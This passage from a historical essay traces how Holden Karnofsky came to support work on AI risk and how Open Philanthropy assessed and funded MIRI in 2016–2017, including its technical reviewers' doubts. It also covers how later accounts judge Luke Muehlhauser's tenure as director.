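Karnofsky went from sceptic to funder in a little over four years. He explained the change in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016).

In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has a community of recognised experts. Since no such experts endorsed SI's arguments, he inferred that they had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. His best guess was that these concerned the difference between tools and agents.

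He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no specific reason for dismissing the risks SI talked about, and were either uninterested or worried about looking unserious.

The reception of *Superintelligence* persuaded Karnofsky more than anything else. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message very similar to SI's, though Bostrom stated it more clearly and carefully. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky did not find the critics convincing, and he saw no AI researcher make the argument he had made about tools. Reports from FLI's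 conference in early 2015 then convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

Progress in AI was another reason. Interest was growing in deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and in reinforcement learning. Karnofsky had expected people to be able to inspect how an advanced AI reached its conclusions, but deep learning seemed to make this extremely hard. Reinforcement learning also seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Both developments, in which SI had no part, weakened the objection he had pressed hardest in 2012.

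He did credit MIRI with improving its operations and addressing some of his criticisms, especially of its lack of focus. The spin-off of CFAR and the sale of the Summit probably contributed a lot to this. He had also come to admire Carl Shulman's reasoning, and mentioned this when discussing his more frequent meetings with people from this community.

Karnofsky did not list any of SI's papers among his reasons. They may have influenced him indirectly, through Bostrom's book, but by his own comparison the book's message was nearly the same as the one SI had been spreading without much success, so the content explains little of why Bostrom succeeded. Bostrom wrote more clearly, he was an Oxford professor, and he published at a time when AI was improving quickly. Karnofsky's account does not show which of these mattered most. SI had worked on writing more clearly in 2011 and 2012 and had gained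 some academic standing by writing with FHI, but it had no control over how quickly AI improved.

By 2015 Karnofsky believed that no academic field had real expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. MIRI's standing with him had greatly improved. His view also means that his 2012 test was harder to pass than he had realised, because most of the experts whose endorsements he wanted had not considered the question.

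### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Karnofsky had changed his view of the cause, but he and his colleagues did not think highly of MIRI's research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, despite "strong reservations" about its technical work, and explained the decision at length. MIRI (2016) called this the largest grant it had received.

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for some of its best recent results and received five from 2015 and 2016. The written papers were reviewed by four technical advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah) and eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors. Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar; its outside reviewer said that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers thought the five results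 together were about what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more time for discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress, so the low marks are weaker evidence against the research. But if outside experts commissioned to review MIRI's work could not recognise when it was good, MIRI still had the problem that quartz had described in 2011.

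The advisers also doubted that the research was relevant. Most did not think that solving MIRI's chosen problems was crucial, and they strongly agreed that doing so was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That scenario mattered most because the AI systems that have advanced so quickly since then rely on deep learning.

These judgements concern MIRI's later mathematics, since nobody reviewed the papers of 2011 and 2012. Open Philanthropy's reasons for making the grant anyway are more relevant to the earlier period. It credited MIRI with being among the first to explain the value alignment problem in detail, in public writing that went back to 2001, the year of *Creating Friendly AI*, which no journal had reviewed. It also credited MIRI with helping to start useful organisations, including CFAR and SPARC, the camp for mathematically gifted pupils. It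 expected the grant to bring more people and a wider range of approaches into the field. Open Philanthropy did not mention a publication from 2011 or 2012 among its reasons.

It also thought that MIRI often communicated in odd and undiplomatic ways, which had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. Muehlhauser had tried to put SI's ideas into ordinary academic language for this reason, but the institute still had this reputation after his papers came out.

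Several of the people who made the assessment had earlier ties to SI. Dewey, by then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research. Christiano, another former associate, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, was one of two people Muehlhauser had described in 2012 as recruited through an article by Bostrom. A major funder thus trusted people from SI's circle to judge the field, though SI can't claim much credit for their careers. Their sympathy with MIRI's aims makes their doubts about its research more convincing.

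Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year, but chose a third of that to show that it saw value in MIRI without fully endorsing it. The following year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate.

### How later accounts treat the period

Later accounts of Muehlhauser's time as director focus more on management than on papers. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he received credit for turning the institute around and making it more professional and better regarded by donors. The timeline also reports that during his tenure, relations improved with AI researchers and with the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014,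 a year before he left, so those relations would probably have improved somewhat under any competent director.

In its review of 2014, MIRI called the creation of a technical field of AI safety a team effort with FHI, CSER, FLI and others. This is fairer than crediting any single organisation. MIRI had defined problems and worked on their mathematics, while groups with better academic connections did more to bring those problems to public attention.

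MIRI now campaigns against building superintelligence at all, and a banner on MIRI's website reads "Do Not Accept the creation of superintelligence."
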